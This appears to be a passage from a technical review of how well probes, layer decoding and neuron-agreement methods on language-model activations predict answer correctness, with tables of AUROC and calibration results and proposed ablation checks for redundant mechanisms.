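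Token probabilities couldn't predict which of its wrong answers Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48). Its stated confidence did much better (0.74), and a probe on the activations at the line break reached 0.96. Activations at the same position also gave some indication of whether Gemma's revised answer would be right (0.61), while its outputs gave none. For Qwen, the AUROC for predicting revised answers from these activations was 0.77.

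Joint ablation revealed redundancy in this signal. The table shows how well Gemma separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by $d'$, which is zero at chance. The ablations were at layer 27.

| Ablated position | $d'$ |
|---|---|
| None | 1.17 |
| Line break | almost unchanged |
| Last token of the answer | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.31 |

Ablating the line break has an effect only when the answer's last token is also ablated. The information at the line break comes from the answer, so the two positions probably hold copies of the same evaluation. The size of the overlap is hard to judge because the last token also represents part of the answer.

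### Probes trained to predict correctness

A researcher can train a probe on answers marked right or wrong instead of using the model's own rating. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events. Each probe combined activations from many tokens into one summary and estimated from it the chance that the forecast was right.

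Probes that read only the question and its accompanying news articles, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. The probe's input is the same for all ten of the model's attempts at a question, so it can detect which questions the model tends to get right, but not which attempts are better. One likely clue is whether the articles mention the answer. The model was right 86–94% of the time when they did, and about 30% when they didn't.

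Calibration depended on how the probe combined the tokens. Probes that learned a weighted average ranked forecasts well but were overconfident. Covariance probes, which also record how activations vary together, ranked them about as well and were much better calibrated. Sarfati and colleagues chose a covariance probe for their main comparison, then repeated the work on other models.

| Model and task | AUROC of probe | AUROC of alternative | Calibration error of probe | Calibration error of alternative |
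|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, news | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, news | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, news | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.102 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3-8B, competition maths | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence, competition maths | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

For news, the alternative is the model's stated confidence. For maths, it is the best score from any output-based method, including token probabilities and recalibrated outputs.

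The calibration figures for news make the probes look better than they are, because each probe was trained on thousands of marked answers while the stated confidence was not corrected. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it depends only on the ranking, which a correction such as temperature scaling leaves unchanged. The probe had no AUROC advantage on the forecasting model. GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer in its reasoning, where the probe could detect it. Without those cases, the probe's lead shrank to 0.055, a difference that could be due to chance. The lead on GLM-4.5-Air remained after a similar check.

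The maths results are stronger, because the probes ranked answers better than token probabilities did on problems harder than the ones they were trained on. However, recalibrating the specially trained model's stated confidence gave a lower calibration error than the probe did.

These probes measure how often answers with similar activations were right in the training data. If the activations show that two mechanisms are using the same cue, and the training data includes enough of their shared mistakes, a probe can learn to give their agreement less weight. But a probe could also do well by detecting hard questions and ignoring the mechanisms, and the results don't show which of these is happening.

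### Decoding from intermediate layers

Another approach tracks how the answer develops through the network. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, applied it to language models that call software tools, where a wrong call could delete a file. They multiplied each layer's activations by the unembedding matrix to get the output the model would give if it stopped at that layer, then measured how similar each early output was to the final one. A classifier combined these similarities with the model's own probability for the call.

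Each method's score is the average number of points earned by an agent that makes a call only when its confidence is high enough. A right call earns 1 point and no call earns 0. A wrong call loses 1 point at medium risk and 9 at high risk. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Confidence estimate | Calibration error | Payoff at medium risk | Payoff at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 0.184 | 0.015 | −0.323 |
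| Recalibrated output probability | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| Output probability and layers | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| Output probability and layers, on tools absent from training | 0.065 | 0.011 | −0.016 |

Recalibrating the output produced almost all of the improvement in calibration. The layers helped separate good tool calls from bad ones, but the gain was small at high risk, where an agent that never makes a call would score zero. The output probability was about three times as important to the classifier as any other feature. For unfamiliar tools, Subramani and colleagues found no significant difference overall between their method and ordinary recalibration.

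Agreement between layers is weak evidence of independent support because each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. Suppose layer 20 of a 32-layer model gives an answer a large lead and later layers don't change it. Layers 20 to 32 will all decode to the same answer, so thirteen layers agree even though only one provided any support. The agreement shows that the answer appeared early and that no later layer overturned it. That may help predict whether the answer is right, but it doesn't show how many mechanisms support it.

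Comparing only what each layer adds would remove the part inherited from earlier layers, but a later layer's addition may still just repeat information from an earlier one.

### Agreement among active neurons

In *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated 64 responses to each problem, recorded which feed-forward neurons contributed most to each response, and selected a response whose set of active neurons overlapped most with those of its closest neighbours.

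Qwen3-4B-Thinking answered each of 60 competition maths problems 64 times, and an average response was right 74.6% of the time. Selecting an answer by neuron overlap raised accuracy to 85.0%, while a simple majority vote among the 64 answers raised it to 86.7%, a difference of one problem. With the Instruct version of the model, neuron overlap reached 55.0% and majority voting 66.7%. Neuron overlap is more useful for code, because correct programs may look different and are hard to put to a vote. On code, it beat the average response in two of three tests with the Thinking model, by one or two percentage points.

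Chen and colleagues also noticed that correct responses to maths problems activated fewer neurons than incorrect ones. Picking the response that activated the fewest gave the right answer 85.0% of the time on the competition problems. But on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, this method scored 92.7%, below the 96.0% for an average response. They suggest that programming draws on a wider range of knowledge.

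Neuron agreement mostly measures repeated support from one model, since all 64 responses come from the same weights. A misconception that affects one response will probably affect many of them and activate similar neurons each time. Using agreement reduces the effect of chance in sampling, which is probably why both this method and majority voting work, but it can't correct an error the model makes consistently.

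### A probe may find only one copy

Probes can also mislead us about how many copies of a signal there are. Suppose two mechanisms produce signals $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a probe estimates the chance of being right as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1s_1+w_2s_2+b)}}.$$

If the signals are always equal in the training data, only the sum of $w_1$ and $w_2$ affects the probe's predictions there. A probe that reads only the first signal does as well as one that reads only the second, or one that splits the same total weight equally between them. The predictions of these probes differ only on new data where one mechanism fails and the other doesn't.

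Removing the direction in activation space that a probe reads may not remove the information, so a model that still performs well after this ablation may still need it. Researchers often conclude from the model's performance that it doesn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains the mistake with activations that contain the same quantity twice, $h = (y, y)$. If the probe reads the first copy, removing it leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe stops working, but a new one can read $y$ from the second copy.

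Jiang found this in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even. After the probe's direction was gone, a newly trained probe was almost as accurate as the original in 58 of 60 runs. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar result for a probe of whether a statement is true.

A better test is to remove one direction, train a new probe, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe can read the quantity. For the odd-or-even task, Jiang removed up to 256 directions from two pretrained models with more than 100 million parameters. The models lost 71% and 89% of their above-chance accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Removing single directions had suggested that the models hardly used the information.

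Most of these removals in the larger models were incomplete, so the true dependence could be greater. The number of directions also may not match the number of mechanisms, since one mechanism can write to many directions.

### When the questions change

On two unfamiliar sets of questions, the forecasting probe was still better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, but its calibration error rose. On sports questions, the probe's error was 0.064, compared with 0.089 for stated confidence. On questions from Al Jazeera news, the probe's error was 0.140, compared with 0.178.

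*Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe that detects when a model has matched the wrong items in a prompt. Without retraining, the probe continued to detect these errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models when the task stayed the same but the vocabulary, surrounding text or amount of interfering information changed.

A change of task can be harder for probes. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes trained on one task largely failed to separate right from wrong long answers on another. Probes trained on each task still worked, so the activations contained the information but represented it differently across tasks.

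Redundant mechanisms could cause a similar failure. A probe may have learned to assign high confidence when two mechanisms agree. If both mechanisms then start to respond to the same misleading cue, the probe can be overconfident in the same way as the output probability, unless something else in the activations shows that this has happened.

### Checking an internal confidence signal

An internal confidence signal should first outperform confidence measured from the output. A fair comparison recalibrates both on the same graded answers and then tests them on new ones. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses three output-based measures: the average entropy of the answer's tokens, the share of repeated attempts that agree, and the probability of "Yes" when the model judges a statement.

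Another strong alternative is to average the model's confidence over different wordings of a question. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) did this with five wordings of each factual statement. For every model in their main comparison, averaging gave more accurate probabilities than the single-wording methods, measured by average squared error. Different wordings may activate different mechanisms, so averaging can catch errors that depend on the phrasing, but a false belief that persists across wordings will still look certain.

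The researcher also has to be clear about what the signal predicts. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) distinguishes predicting whether a computer program works from predicting whether a model's verdict on it is right. A probe that perfectly predicted the verdict itself would repeat all of the model's mistakes.

The next check is to freeze the probe and its calibration, then measure AUROC and calibration error while changing first the subject, then the source of the questions, and finally the task. If only calibration gets worse, a few new marked answers may be enough to correct it, but rescaling won't help if AUROC falls to chance.

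Ablating the mechanisms one at a time and together can show whether the confidence signal in the activations follows the margin or the evidence. For example, two mechanisms might each be right 80% of the time and agree on an answer.

| Relation between the mechanisms | Margin before and after removing one | Probability the evidence justifies, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 2.77 and 1.39 | 80% and 80% |
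| Independent | 2.77 and 1.39 | 94% and 80% |

The margin halves in both cases. A signal that measures independent support should fall only in the second case, and removing both mechanisms should reduce it to chance in either case. The result needs some caution because an ablation can produce activations unlike any the probe was trained on. Ablating random components of similar size would show how much of the change comes from this mismatch.

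The last check is whether the mechanisms are wrong on the same inputs. One way to find each mechanism's own answer is to ablate the others jointly and record which answer wins. For two mechanisms, the overlap in their errors is

$$r = \frac{P(\text{both wrong})}{P(\text{first wrong})\,P(\text{second wrong})}.$$

Suppose two mechanisms are each wrong on 20% of 1,000 inputs. If their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 40 inputs, which gives a ratio of 1. Exact copies would both be wrong on 200, for a ratio of 5.

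A ratio above 1 doesn't prove that the mechanisms are copies, because hard questions can cause two different mechanisms to fail together. But whether or not they are copies, adding their log odds without a discount overstates the evidence. Researchers could therefore group inputs that have the same output margin by their ratio, and check whether the internal signal is lower in the groups where the mechanisms fail together more often.
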